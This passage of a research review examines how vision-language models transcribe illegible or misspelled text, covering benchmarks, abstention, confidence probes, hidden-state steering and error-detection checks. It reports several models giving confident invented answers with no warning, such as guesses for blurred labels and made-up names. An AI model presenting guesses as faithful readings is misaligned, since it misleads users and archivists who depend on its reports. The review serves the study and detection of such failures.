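Measurements inside Qwen3-VL-4B support the same conclusion. The FaithC4 researchers compared the model's last-layer vectors for each scrambled word and its original. Of the 20 scrambled words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of words whose two vectors were most alike. The model gave extra attention to the scrambled words, but the amount of attention did not predict which ones it would restore.

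In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) give attention a larger role. They compared layers within a model and found that those with more attention on the text region assigned less probability to the wrong word. They then mixed the best such layer's output into the final layer with a weight of 10%. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on their benchmark from 48.3 to 53.8, but LLaVA-NeXT's by only 0.6 points.

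The improvement suggests that Qwen's intermediate layers held some of the right information but it did not reach the output. This doesn't contradict the FaithC4 result, which comes from comparing words rather than layers.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, has 1,730 questions about text in photographs, many of them about numbers, fragments and rare words. GPT-4o scored 45.3 and people scored 96.8. In the researchers' examples, models read an edited sign saying "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL". The score does not separate such corrections from other errors, which matters because many of the photographs are hard to read. The models tested are also now old.

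Even SceneFaith's conventional class includes some misreadings. When the misspelling swapped a lower-case "l" and "i", models gave the usual word 59.78% of the time, compared with 37.17% for other swaps of similar letters. A model that writes "leopard" for "ieopard" may have corrected the spelling or misread the first letter.

### Instructions, reasoning and training

Models may rewrite some text because they treat typos as mistakes to fix. A FaithC4 experiment tested this by warning the model that the page might contain typos and telling it not to correct them. This reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's extra word errors due to scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points, but raised its error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

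Reasoning before answering can make rewriting more frequent. SceneFaith includes three sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. At 8B, the rewriting rate was 19.46% for Instruct and 37.90% for Thinking. At 32B, the rates were 27.53% and 44.43%. At 235B, they were almost equal, at 32.39% and 32.27%.

In one case, the 8B Thinking model repeated the printed string "uher" in its reasoning, questioned it and answered "usher". Such cases seem rare, since only seven of the 895 conventional answers from the Thinking models came with reasoning that contained both spellings. The two versions also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the result is similar to that on the Uruguayan pages, where Qwen 3.6 reproduced fewer names exactly with its reasoning mode on.

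Training can also make a model less likely to substitute the usual word for the one on the page. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, the share of clear words it copied exactly rose from 66.07% to 83.35%. Part of that gain may come from the model learning that words in this kind of image are usually misspelled.

### Pages of random letters

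Liang and colleagues also removed context altogether. They replaced every word on their pages with two to ten random letters in mixed case, so neither vocabulary nor grammar could help. The table gives average precision for six of the systems and modes they tested.

| System | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |
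| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline, was the most accurate of the six on random letters, but on ordinary text only DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny mode was less accurate. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition".

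The experiment shows that these models need familiar words to read accurately, but it doesn't show that they make up familiar words without reading. In the published example, the model turned "EYuoV qUtjpy" into "E'vuol u'qtippy", which is a poor reading of the marks but isn't fluent text. With ordinary words, the same partial evidence might be enough to identify the right one, and that would be a legitimate use of context.

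Other results also suggest that VLMs can copy nonsense under easier conditions. On the FaithC4 pages, where only about 4% of the words were random strings, Qwen3-VL-4B misread 1.77% of those strings, less than half its error rate on the scrambled words. Random strings resemble no particular word, so there is no obvious word to restore. Whole pages of mixed-case strings are much further from anything in a model's training data, and the models in Liang and colleagues' comparison are mostly older.

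### Text that a model cannot decode

Two experiments come closer to the case of the blotted surname, because the model can get little or nothing from the marks. In the first, Liang and colleagues fitted more and more of a story into a single image and had DeepSeek-OCR transcribe it in Base mode. At 2,500 tokens of text, the model transcribed the opening lines almost perfectly. At 3,000, it turned a sentence about a phonograph in a bookstore on Xingfu Road into one about the growth of the Internet, although the sentence still ended at a bookstore on "Kingfisher Road".

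At 3,500 and 4,000 tokens, the model got stuck repeating itself. At 8,000, it wrote a stock sentence describing the text as a placeholder for an image, and beyond 8,500 it produced only formatting code. So the model invented fluent text when it could still read a few words, and its output became obviously broken on denser pages. But this is one published example, and the researchers don't report whether a person could have read the denser images.

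*GlotOCR Bench* tests 14 models on legible text in 158 scripts, most of which the models cannot read. All the models did fairly well on the Latin alphabet, but on the 148 least common scripts even the best model transcribed only 7.7% of the samples with a character error rate of 5% or less. On average across all scripts, the models answered in the correct script 12.5% of the time and in a different one 68.4% of the time. They returned nothing in 6.0% of cases, and the rest was mostly stray digits and punctuation.

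When models wrote in the wrong script, it was usually a common one and often related to the right one, such as Greek for Coptic or Arabic for Syriac. Telling GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in the image made no difference for 125 of 149 scripts, so choosing the wrong alphabet does not fully explain the failure.

These results show that most models write something when they cannot read the text, but they don't show that the models invent sentences. The benchmark classifies output only by its script, so a model that misreads each Coptic letter as the most similar Greek one falls into the same class as a model that makes up an unrelated Greek sentence. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the output changes when the text in the image changes.

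### An experiment on illegible text

The tests on altered words and signs partly support the contextual view, because the pull towards expected text gradually strengthens as the marks get weaker and follows the relative probability of the two readings. They also show that some models give context too much weight. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking copied 47.50% of the clear misspellings in their scenes and 67.86% when the same pixels were placed on grey, so the model often followed the scene even when the marks were good enough to read.

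The rates from these tests on misspelled signs can't be applied to a blot that hides a whole surname, because a misspelled sign always has visible letters that show its actual spelling, and the blot leaves no letters for the model to override.

A suitable experiment would run from one case to the other. Researchers could render ledger entries that differ only in the surname, such as "Harker" and "Barker", and cover the name in steps until nothing shows. Other entries on the page would point to one name, to the other or to neither. At each step, two differences would measure what determines the output:

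page effect = P(writes "Harker" | "Harker" on page) − P(writes "Harker" | "Barker" on page)

context effect = P(writes "Harker" | context favours Harker) − P(writes "Harker" | context favours Barker)

The page effect is measured by comparing pages that have the same context but different names, and the context effect by comparing pages that have the same name but different contexts. When the name is completely covered, the two versions of a page with the same context are identical, so the page effect must be zero. Any name the model then writes comes from context or from its general expectations. The share of covered places where it writes a name is the rate of invention, which the existing tests do not measure.

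People who see only the covered word should decide at which step it becomes illegible. The test should include amounts and dates as well as names, because context can seldom supply those. With 300 fully covered words, the measured rate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true rate. Some blots should also cover blank paper, where there is no hidden word for the model to recover.

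How the two effects changed would matter as much as the final rate. If the context effect grew steadily as the page effect shrank, invented names would look like an extreme case of the process that turns "ieopard" into "leopard". If a model's output instead matched the marks until late and then suddenly switched to whole phrases unrelated to the page, as DeepSeek-OCR's did between 2,500 and 3,000 tokens, that would suggest hallucinated text is a separate kind of failure.

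## Whether models can tell that they cannot read

When a model writes "Parker" where a blot covers a surname, it may or may not have detected that the name is illegible. If it has, training might teach it to act on that signal, or a separate program might read the signal directly. Researchers have looked for the signal in the model's output, where it can write "[illegible]", decline to answer or state how confident it is, and in its internal state, meaning the probabilities and vectors it computes while producing each token. The output and the internal state often give conflicting evidence.

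### Blurred labels in scientific figures

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* tests a case similar to the blotted surname. In its benchmark, SciFigBench, 228 blurred labels are impossible to recover and 215 can be inferred from the rest of the figure. Eight models answered a question about each label, such as what the second legend entry was, with no hint that it was blurred. In a separate run, they described the whole figure.

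GPT-4o judged whether each response acknowledged that something was unclear, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was right. A response could both acknowledge the blur and offer a guess. The table covers seven of the eight models. For recoverable labels, it shows how many of the specific answers each model gave were correct.

| Model | Unrecoverable, admitted when asked | Unrecoverable, admitted in description | Recoverable, correct when asked | Recoverable, correct in description |
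|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 59% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 23% | 59% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 7% | 0% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 3% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2% | 14% | 41% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 2% | 15% | 35% |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the unrecoverable labels and acknowledged a problem for 8%, so between 88% and 92% of its responses were guesses with no warning. In one chart, the hidden label was "Academic Funding" and the model answered "Customer Support", which was not a category in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases. (One figure caption gives 90%, but the figure is 71% in both the text and the main table.) Llama 4 Maverick had the second-highest rate, at 19%.

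General ability doesn't explain the gap between the top two models. When describing unblurred figures, GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 and the other scored 90.2.

When models gave an answer, they were right 14% to 66% of the time for recoverable labels and 5% to 14% for unrecoverable ones. This suggests that the models used context and that the sorting of labels into these two groups mostly worked. But a correct answer counted the same whether or not the model indicated that it had inferred the label.

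The researchers think that direct questions push models towards a definite answer, possibly because their training rewards helpfulness. That fits GPT-5.2, which acknowledged the blur more often in descriptions than in answers to direct questions, but Gemini did the opposite. Unlike an answer to a direct question, a description can also leave a label out. Transcription is somewhere between the two, since the model is expected to write something for every word but isn't asked about a particular one.

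GPT-5.2 can decline to answer in other circumstances. When asked about information that a chart never contained, such as statistical significance, it scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means it clearly refused to make something up. The prompt for those questions included an instruction to say if something was not in the figure, which probably explains part of the difference.

Human annotators checked GPT-4o's scoring of the descriptions, but not its judgements about blurred labels. GPT-4o flagged only two of the 30 descriptions in which people had found hallucinated content. Deciding whether an answer names a label is much easier, so GPT-4o's errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but differences of a few points among the other models mean little.

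### Prompts with no image

A more extreme test removes the image altogether. OpenAI did this with an existing benchmark in August 2025. *MIRAGE* (2026) later gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without their images, either asking as if the image were there or telling the model that it was missing and asking for a best guess. On medical benchmarks, the model did as well or better when it was not told that the image was missing. *MIRAGE* concludes that the model works in a different mode when it is asked to guess.

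A missing image ought to be easy to notice, because the input contains no image vectors. A model that answers anyway therefore reveals more about what it has learned to do than about what it can perceive. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Standard training minimises a loss averaged over examples that each have an image V, a question Q and an answer A:

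loss = −average of log p(A | Q, V)

If no training example has a missing or mismatched image, the loss does not depend on what the model does in that situation, and more data of the same kind cannot change this. The model then infers the missing image's content from the question, and can often answer correctly. On 46.1% of the questions in that study, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly with no image.

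The argument is less direct for blots, because training data may well contain damaged pages, and complete transcriptions of those pages would reward guessing.

### Results for newer models

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested several newer models on text too small to read. Online services often shrink large images before the model receives them, so the model may be unable to read a word that is legible in the original file. The researchers printed random five-character codes in different sizes and asked each model to copy the code, state whether it could read it and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

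The seven models were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model had a text size that it could read half the time. When the text was less than half that size, no model copied any code correctly, and the models rarely claimed to have read one. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave highly confident answers 98% of the time, and all of those answers said that the code was unreadable.

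So recent models can report that text is illegible, at least when they are asked directly about legibility and the text is a random code, which they can't guess from language patterns. An ordinary transcription task doesn't include that question, and a model can replace a blotted surname with a plausible guess.

The same models did worse when a plausible answer was available. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, each with a "not enough detail" option. They then examined the questions that a model answered correctly when given the photograph in enlarged pieces but not when given it whole. Claude and Gemini chose "not enough detail" in about half of these cases. In most of the rest, Claude gave a wrong answer with low confidence. Confident errors made up only 5% to 9% of all Claude's cases, compared with 43% to 48% of Gemini's. Vohra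 and Xu attribute the change in Gemini's behaviour to the multiple-choice format, which always offers a plausible guess. A language prior similarly supplies a plausible guess for a hidden surname.

Tests on text that people can read, but models often cannot, give a mixed picture:

- **Prescriptions.** *RxScribe Bench* (2026) covers handwritten prescriptions from India. GPT-5.6 attempted hard-to-read fields about 11 percentage points less often than clear ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only about 7.5 points less often. Claude Opus 5 filled in nearly three times as many blank fields as GPT-5.6, and Gemini more than twice as many.
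- **Urdu handwriting.** In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of 2,465 images, all of them unusually hard for a fluent reader too. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite declined none.
- **Braille.** *Learning to Read Braille* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote "hello world" for eight unrelated images. It repeated wrong guesses of this kind in 44 outputs, compared with 11 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer model instead returned nothing for 52 of 259 images.

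Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most likely to report that it could not read a blurred label, but it was also among the most likely to attempt a badly written prescription and to fill in a blank field. Caution therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. GPT-6.1 Sol's empty Braille outputs are easier to notice than "hello world", but they may be failures to produce an answer rather than abstentions.

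This evidence covers older flagship models and small and mid-sized models from the newest families. There seem to be no published results on illegible text for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Instructions to abstain

*Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that telling models to abstain when uncertain made them almost perfectly reliable in several tests on ordinary photographs. The instruction did not work for classifying galaxies, which Wang and Nalisnick attribute to a lack of specialised knowledge. Old handwriting is probably more like the galaxies than the photographs, because a model that has seen little of a script has a poor basis for judging whether it has read it correctly.

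The instruction can also make a model decline too often. In *Dr. No* (2026), it greatly improved results on one benchmark's unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. An archivist who gave a similar instruction might get "[illegible]" in place of many words that the model would otherwise have read correctly.

The wording of the option to decline can also matter. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an outlined object from four options. When a fifth option said that the image was too unclear to decide, the models chose it more often at about the visibility where their accuracy fell. When the fifth option was "I don't know" instead, one model kept picking an object in thicker fog. Naming the reason may help because it refers to the image, whereas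 "I don't know" could also refer to the model's knowledge.

### Stated confidence and token probability

A program with access to a model's probabilities can use them as a measure of confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared this measure with the confidence that models state in words. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters, identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options for each. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the photographs, such as blur and low light, at three levels each.

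The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

| Condition | Wrong answers in 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
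| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, so it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its token probabilities separated them far better in most conditions. Some of the separation scores are based on very few errors, though, and the score for undamaged photographs is based on just one. SmolVLM rarely stated a confidence, and its token probabilities were a weaker guide to whether its answers were right.

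In severe low light, the model got 78% of the answers wrong, but its stated confidence was still 0.87 and its average token probability had fallen by only 0.057. Fauzan and Surya found the same problem in the thickest fog, where four of their five models were no more accurate than chance but had an average internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. Token probability thus worked best on images that the models could mostly read and worst on illegible ones, where it is most needed.

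One reason is that expectation alone can make a token probable, as with "Taylor" under the blot. In fog, too, a model may strongly favour one object because of what is still visible in the scene, or simply because it is biased towards that option.

For answers of several tokens, researchers need a single number. *Reading Between the Lines* uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

s = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

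If a model gives "Par" a probability of 10% and "ker" 95%, the score for "Parker" is their geometric mean, √(0.10 × 0.95), or about 31%, while the probability of the whole name is 9.5%. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it also lets a predictable ending raise the score of a word whose beginning was a guess.

### Probes on hidden states and attention

*Reading Between the Lines* tests whether a model's internal vectors contain a better signal. At each layer, a VLM computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state, and attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, including the image tokens. A probe is a small separate network, trained without changing the VLM, that takes some of these values and predicts whether the answer is right.

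The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B on four sets of questions about text in images and video. For each question, the VLM wrote an answer, a scoring program compared it with the correct one, and the probe learned to predict the result. The two most successful designs were:

- **Hidden-state probe.** The researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the answer and trained one probe for each layer. They picked the five layers that did best on separate validation data, and those five probes voted.
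- **Attention probe.** They averaged the attention that the answer paid to the image tokens, kept the figures for each layer and attention head separate, and trained one probe on all of them.

Abstention accuracy is the share of decisions in which the system keeps a right answer or withholds a wrong one. The table gives the average over the four datasets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
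| Prompt to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| Model rates its own answer from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| VLM trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Attention probe | 0.721 | 0.737 (no video) |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The paper reports a 7.6% gain for the hidden-state probe over the best baselines, but the averages in its results table suggest a smaller lead. For Qwen, the probe is 2.8 percentage points ahead of the trained judge, and for Gemma it is 1.3 points ahead of agreement between answers. The probe's advantage is that it did well on both models and needs only one pass through the VLM.

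Qwen's other scores show that its own statements were a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. When told to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, it almost never did, so its score of 0.427 is the share of questions it answered correctly. A system that withheld every answer would have scored about 0.57, close to the 0.604 for Qwen's own ratings. The probe and token probability both scored clearly higher than those ratings.

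A probe that predicts errors accurately doesn't by itself show that the model holds information about its own failure. Hidden states also carry information about the image and the question, so a probe could learn that small print and long answers tend to lead to errors. A useful control would be a classifier of similar size given only measurements of the image, such as sharpness and text height. If it predicted errors as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy could be explained without assuming that the VLM held any information about its own reliability.

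Like Guan and colleagues' tags, the probes are meant to detect wrong answers rather than illegible text, so even a perfect probe would not flag "Harker" if the model guessed it correctly from illegible text.

### Middle layers and unfamiliar data

Single-layer probes on three of the four datasets worked best in the middle of the network, at about layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. On OCRBench v2, the most varied dataset, accuracy rose early and stayed high through the later layers. The researchers believe that training a model to follow instructions weakens the signal near the output. Liu and colleagues' finding that some middle layers gave less probability to the wrong word is consistent with this. But the last layers also have to choose the next token, so they might carry less of this information even without such training.

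To test whether the probes had learned something general, the researchers trained them on HierText, a set of photographs containing text, and then altered its test examples in four ways. They covered text with white boxes, added noise to the image, changed the question to ask about text that wasn't there, or started the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The probes averaged 0.825 on these tests, better than on most of the original data.

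The white boxes closely resemble a blot, so this result is encouraging. But covering the relevant text should make most answers wrong, so a probe that always recommended abstention would also score well. The last alteration is also a weak test of perception, since the probe could be responding to the doubtful words rather than to difficulty in reading.

The probes transferred much less well between whole datasets. The hidden-state probe trained on Qwen's answers about charts, maps and web pages scored 0.763 on new questions of the same kind but averaged only 0.537 on the other three datasets, where withholding every answer would have scored about 0.61. Probes trained on the more varied OCRBench v2 transferred better. The attention probe trained on it averaged 0.675 on the other datasets across both models, slightly above agreement between answers at about 0.66. Agreement, which requires no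 training, was the most reliable method overall.

An archive that wanted to use a probe would therefore need checked transcriptions of its own pages, or of a wide variety of pages. These experiments also used short answers to questions. In a full-page transcription, a probe would have to flag individual words, because an average over the whole output would hide one invented surname among hundreds of correctly copied words.

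### From a signal to its use

Even if a probe detects that a model cannot read something, the model may not use that information when it chooses its next word. To find out, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether the output changes.

*TRAPSBench* (2026) does this with video questions. Its researchers took pairs of questions, one answerable and one not, and averaged Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states at layer 20 for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. While the model answered questions from a different dataset, they added a multiple of v to its hidden states:

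h → h + αv

With a positive α, the model declined to answer 90% to 100% of the answerable questions in some tests. One of the strongest effects came from applying a direction found with badly posed questions about undamaged video to questions where the difficulty was visual. The model seems to have something like a control for abstention that works across different kinds of unanswerable question.

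*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 27B on questions with an option to abstain. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing trials with a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining to trials with a small gap. The direction therefore partly represents the tendency to abstain, so its effect on abstention is less surprising.

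Both studies show that researchers can make a model abstain, or stop it from abstaining, by changing its hidden states. Neither shows that an illegible word normally has this effect. Pushing the hidden states far enough in some direction might produce a refusal regardless of what that direction usually represents.

A better test for transcription would exchange the signal between two copies of a page that are identical except that a blot covers one surname. Researchers would compare many such pairs at the point where the model is about to write the name, and find a direction d, of length 1, that separates legible names from covered ones. It should come from this comparison and not from right and wrong answers, so that lucky guesses don't blur the distinction. On new pages, they would then replace only the part of the hidden state that lies along d:

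h′ = h + (c − d·h)d

Here d·h is the current strength of the signal and c is its strength in the other copy of the page. Because c comes from a real page, the change stays within the model's normal range.

Suppose a model writes "[illegible]" for half of the covered names. If it uses this signal, giving it the value from the legible copy should make it write "[illegible]" less often and invent more names. The reverse exchange should sometimes make it write "[illegible]" for a legible name. Exchanging the values along a random direction should do neither, and the rest of the line should stay the same. If exchanging the values along d did not change the output, the signal would be present there but unused, although the model might still rely on the same information in another form.

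If a model almost never abstains, there are hardly any abstentions to remove, so only the reverse exchange could reveal anything. Running the test before and after training the model to tag doubtful words would be more informative. If the exchange affected the output only after training, the training probably connected an existing signal to the output. If no usable direction existed before training, the model would have had to learn to detect illegible text as well as to mark it.

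## Finding hallucinated text without a correct transcription

A user who has only a page image and the model's transcription can't calculate an error rate, and a plausibility score is a poor substitute. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers*, points out that fluent inventions do well on dictionary checks and language-model scoring because neither uses the page. "Parker" would pass both. A useful check has to use the image, either by getting another reading of it or by measuring it directly. Unlike probes and token probabilities, the checks below don't require access to the model's internals.

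### Runaway outputs in Devanagari

Outputs that run far past the end of the text are the easiest failures to detect. For *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) rendered 100 Hindi sentences as clean images and made blurred, noisy and low-resolution copies. On the blurred copies, DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate (CER) was 111.8% over the whole set, but its median per sentence was only 1.50%. Two of the 100 outputs were badly wrong. The longest output was 71.6 times the length of the correct text and alone added about 71 points to the mean CER per sentence, which was 73.65%.

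Limits on repetition or length catch such outputs. Unlimited-OCR has a rule against repeating the same sequence of tokens, and its output under blur never exceeded 3.8 times the correct length. A program can also look for loops afterwards. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* counts a loop when a phrase of two to four words occurs at least three times. When models corrected Tesseract's readings with access to the image, this rule found loops in 3.37% of outputs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.42% from Qwen3-VL-8B and none from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The rule would need adjusting for a ledger, where a phrase such as "Paid to John" may well occur three times on a page.

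Programs can also detect refusals and text in the wrong script. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* excluded both, along with loops, before comparing error rates.

None of these limits catches a wrong word of about the right length. Singh also tested 300 scans of real printed Devanagari, mostly single words and short phrases. DeepSeek-OCR's median CER on these scans was 100%, but its outputs averaged 1.1 times the correct length, so a length limit would have passed most of them. Short images put models designed for whole pages at a disadvantage, but a user who gave them such images would have had no warning from the output length.

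A high average error rate may come from a few extremely long outputs or from most outputs being somewhat too long. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) reports a character error rate of 154.81% for DeepSeek-OCR on single-line formulas and attributes such rates to insertions. Substituted and missing characters together can't exceed 100% of the correct text's length, so the added characters came to at least 54.81% of it. Without a median, the figure doesn't show which of the two patterns produced it.

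### Repeated sampling

Another check is to run the same model several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens and flag the places where the outputs differ. The usual score is one minus the ratio of character edits between two outputs to the length of the longer one. Over a whole line, this score has the same weakness as CER, because reading "Harker" as "Parker" lowers the score less than reading "John" as "Jolm". A threshold between those two scores would flag the harmless misspelling and miss the changed surname. The program should therefore align the outputs word by word and treat any difference in a name or number as a warning.

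Most published OCR studies of sampling use it to choose a better transcription rather than to detect errors. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2-VL-72B three times at a temperature of 0.7 and selected among the outputs by agreement. The three runs scored 854, 865 and 865 out of 1,000 on a standard benchmark, and the selected outputs scored 875, but a single run of the same model without randomness scored 888. Karamolegkou and colleagues also found that sampling did not systematically improve error rates and that it made the worst failures worse for some models, especially DeepSeek-OCR. It seems better to keep the transcription produced without randomness and use the samples only to check it. Agreement between samples worked fairly well as a check on short answers about text in images.

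*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) warns that sampling misses inventions that the model repeats every time. If a model gives an invented name probability p, n independent samples will all contain it with probability pⁿ. If "Parker" has a probability of 10%, five samples would almost never all contain it. If "Taylor" has a probability of 95%, all five would contain it 77% of the time, even though the blot hides the name completely.

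A temperature below 1 makes this worse because it shifts probability toward the most likely token. At 0.7, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens become 88% and 12%. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models in general, that detection techniques measure consistency rather than correctness.

### Agreement between models

Using several different models should help, because they are less likely to share a mistake. Consensus Entropy is the best-known version of this check for OCR. Each model transcribes the image, then a program measures the edit distance between every pair of outputs and combines the results into one disagreement score. If the score is below a threshold, the program merges the outputs, giving more weight to those closest to the others. Otherwise, it sends the image and the earlier readings to a stronger model.

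The exact calculation is unclear. The entropy formula, as printed, gives three identical outputs the highest possible entropy because their similarities to one another are equal, but the score is meant to be lowest in that case.

The most relevant test used 1,000 PDF pages that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had transcribed and a person had graded for quality. A separate paper, *OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025), describes the dataset. One method had a second VLM judge the transcription against the image. The other had that VLM transcribe the page itself and measured how much the two transcriptions differed. The table gives F1 for sorting pages into four quality bands.

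| Second model | As a judge | By agreement | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 | 42.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 42.1% is therefore relative and applies only to the smallest model. The other overall scores are averages of the four bands, and by that method GPT-4o's score by agreement would be 50.4 instead of 48.0. Agreement worked better than judging for the worst pages with all three models, but GPT-4o recognised the best pages more reliably by judging than by agreement.

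These scores are for whole pages, so they don't show how often agreement finds an invented word. On Blur-OCR, which scores individual words, an ensemble did better than one model's entropy but worse than a model trained to tag.

### When models agree on the wrong word

Zhang and colleagues assume that correct outputs agree and incorrect ones differ. This holds for many misreadings and for the unreadable patch on the Uruguayan microfilm, where different models produced different words. It fails when models have similar priors about the text.

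On SceneFaith, the benchmark of misspelled signs, Cheng and colleagues found that three models gave the same answer for 474 of 781 images, and 18 of those shared answers were wrong. Adding a fourth model and requiring all four to agree removed 165 correct answers and none of the 18 wrong ones, which raised the error rate among accepted answers from 3.8% to 5.8%. A fourth model biased toward the same text adds little evidence, and its own misreadings exclude correct answers that the other three share.

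Illegible text could produce the same problem even when the models are very uncertain. OCR systems usually print their most likely reading. If two models each give "Parker" a 10% probability and every other surname a lower one, both will print "Parker" every time. Sampling from each model would reveal that uncertainty, so the two methods work better together.

Models with different names may also be closely related. olmOCR-2-7B began as a Qwen2.5-VL model, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Relatedness made little difference on the PDF pages, where Zhang and colleagues used agreement to separate good transcriptions from bad ones. The AUROC was 0.923 when the other models were InternVL and GPT-4o, and 0.918 when they were other Qwen models. But 81% of the transcriptions were graded good or excellent, so the models probably had little illegible text to guess at.

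### Comparison with conventional OCR

A conventional OCR engine should be a more independent check than another VLM, because it ties each character to a strip of the image. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) shows examples in which its conventional recogniser keeps deliberate misspellings that several VLMs correct. Its developers chose the examples, but the tests on altered pages support the same conclusion.

For this check, a program runs both systems on the page, aligns their words and flags the differences. The conventional engine would usually output a gap or a few stray characters for a blot, so the VLM's "Parker" would be flagged. The check should also find names that a VLM has added to a list, because the engine finds no ink for them.

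The engine makes many errors of its own. On the Uruguayan pages, even a perfect VLM transcription would differ from DocTR's at about three words in ten. In Singh's tests, the median CER of EasyOCR, another conventional engine, rose from about 2% on clean rendered sentences to 16.7% on real scans. Engines built for print are even less useful on handwriting. A program could avoid many false alarms by ignoring differences of one or two letters, but it would then also miss substitutions such as "Parker" for "Harker".

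No one seems to have published a measurement of how many invented words this comparison finds. The comparison is probably most useful on fairly clean print, where the engine is accurate enough that a disagreement suggests the model is wrong.

### A second copy of the same text

Some archives hold typed copies of handwritten documents, which are a better check on a transcription than any second program's output. Beskorovainyi used a VLM-style pipeline to transcribe the papers of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, which include manuscripts filed with typed copies. He had both versions transcribed and measured the share of words on which the two transcriptions agreed. The typed page is much easier to read, so most disagreements come from errors in reading the handwriting.

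For 55 pairs, a published edition also supplied the correct text. The two readings agreed on a median of 35% of words, and the median accuracy of the handwritten reading was 34%. Pages with higher agreement also tended to have more accurate handwritten readings, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.92 for the 32 pairs in which the edition closely matched the typed copy.

The comparison also shows how little the transcription's own warnings covered. The instructions required a question mark beside every uncertain reading, but handwritten pages had only 3.9 marks per 100 words. Across all 1,759 pairs, the two readings agreed on a median of 37% of words.

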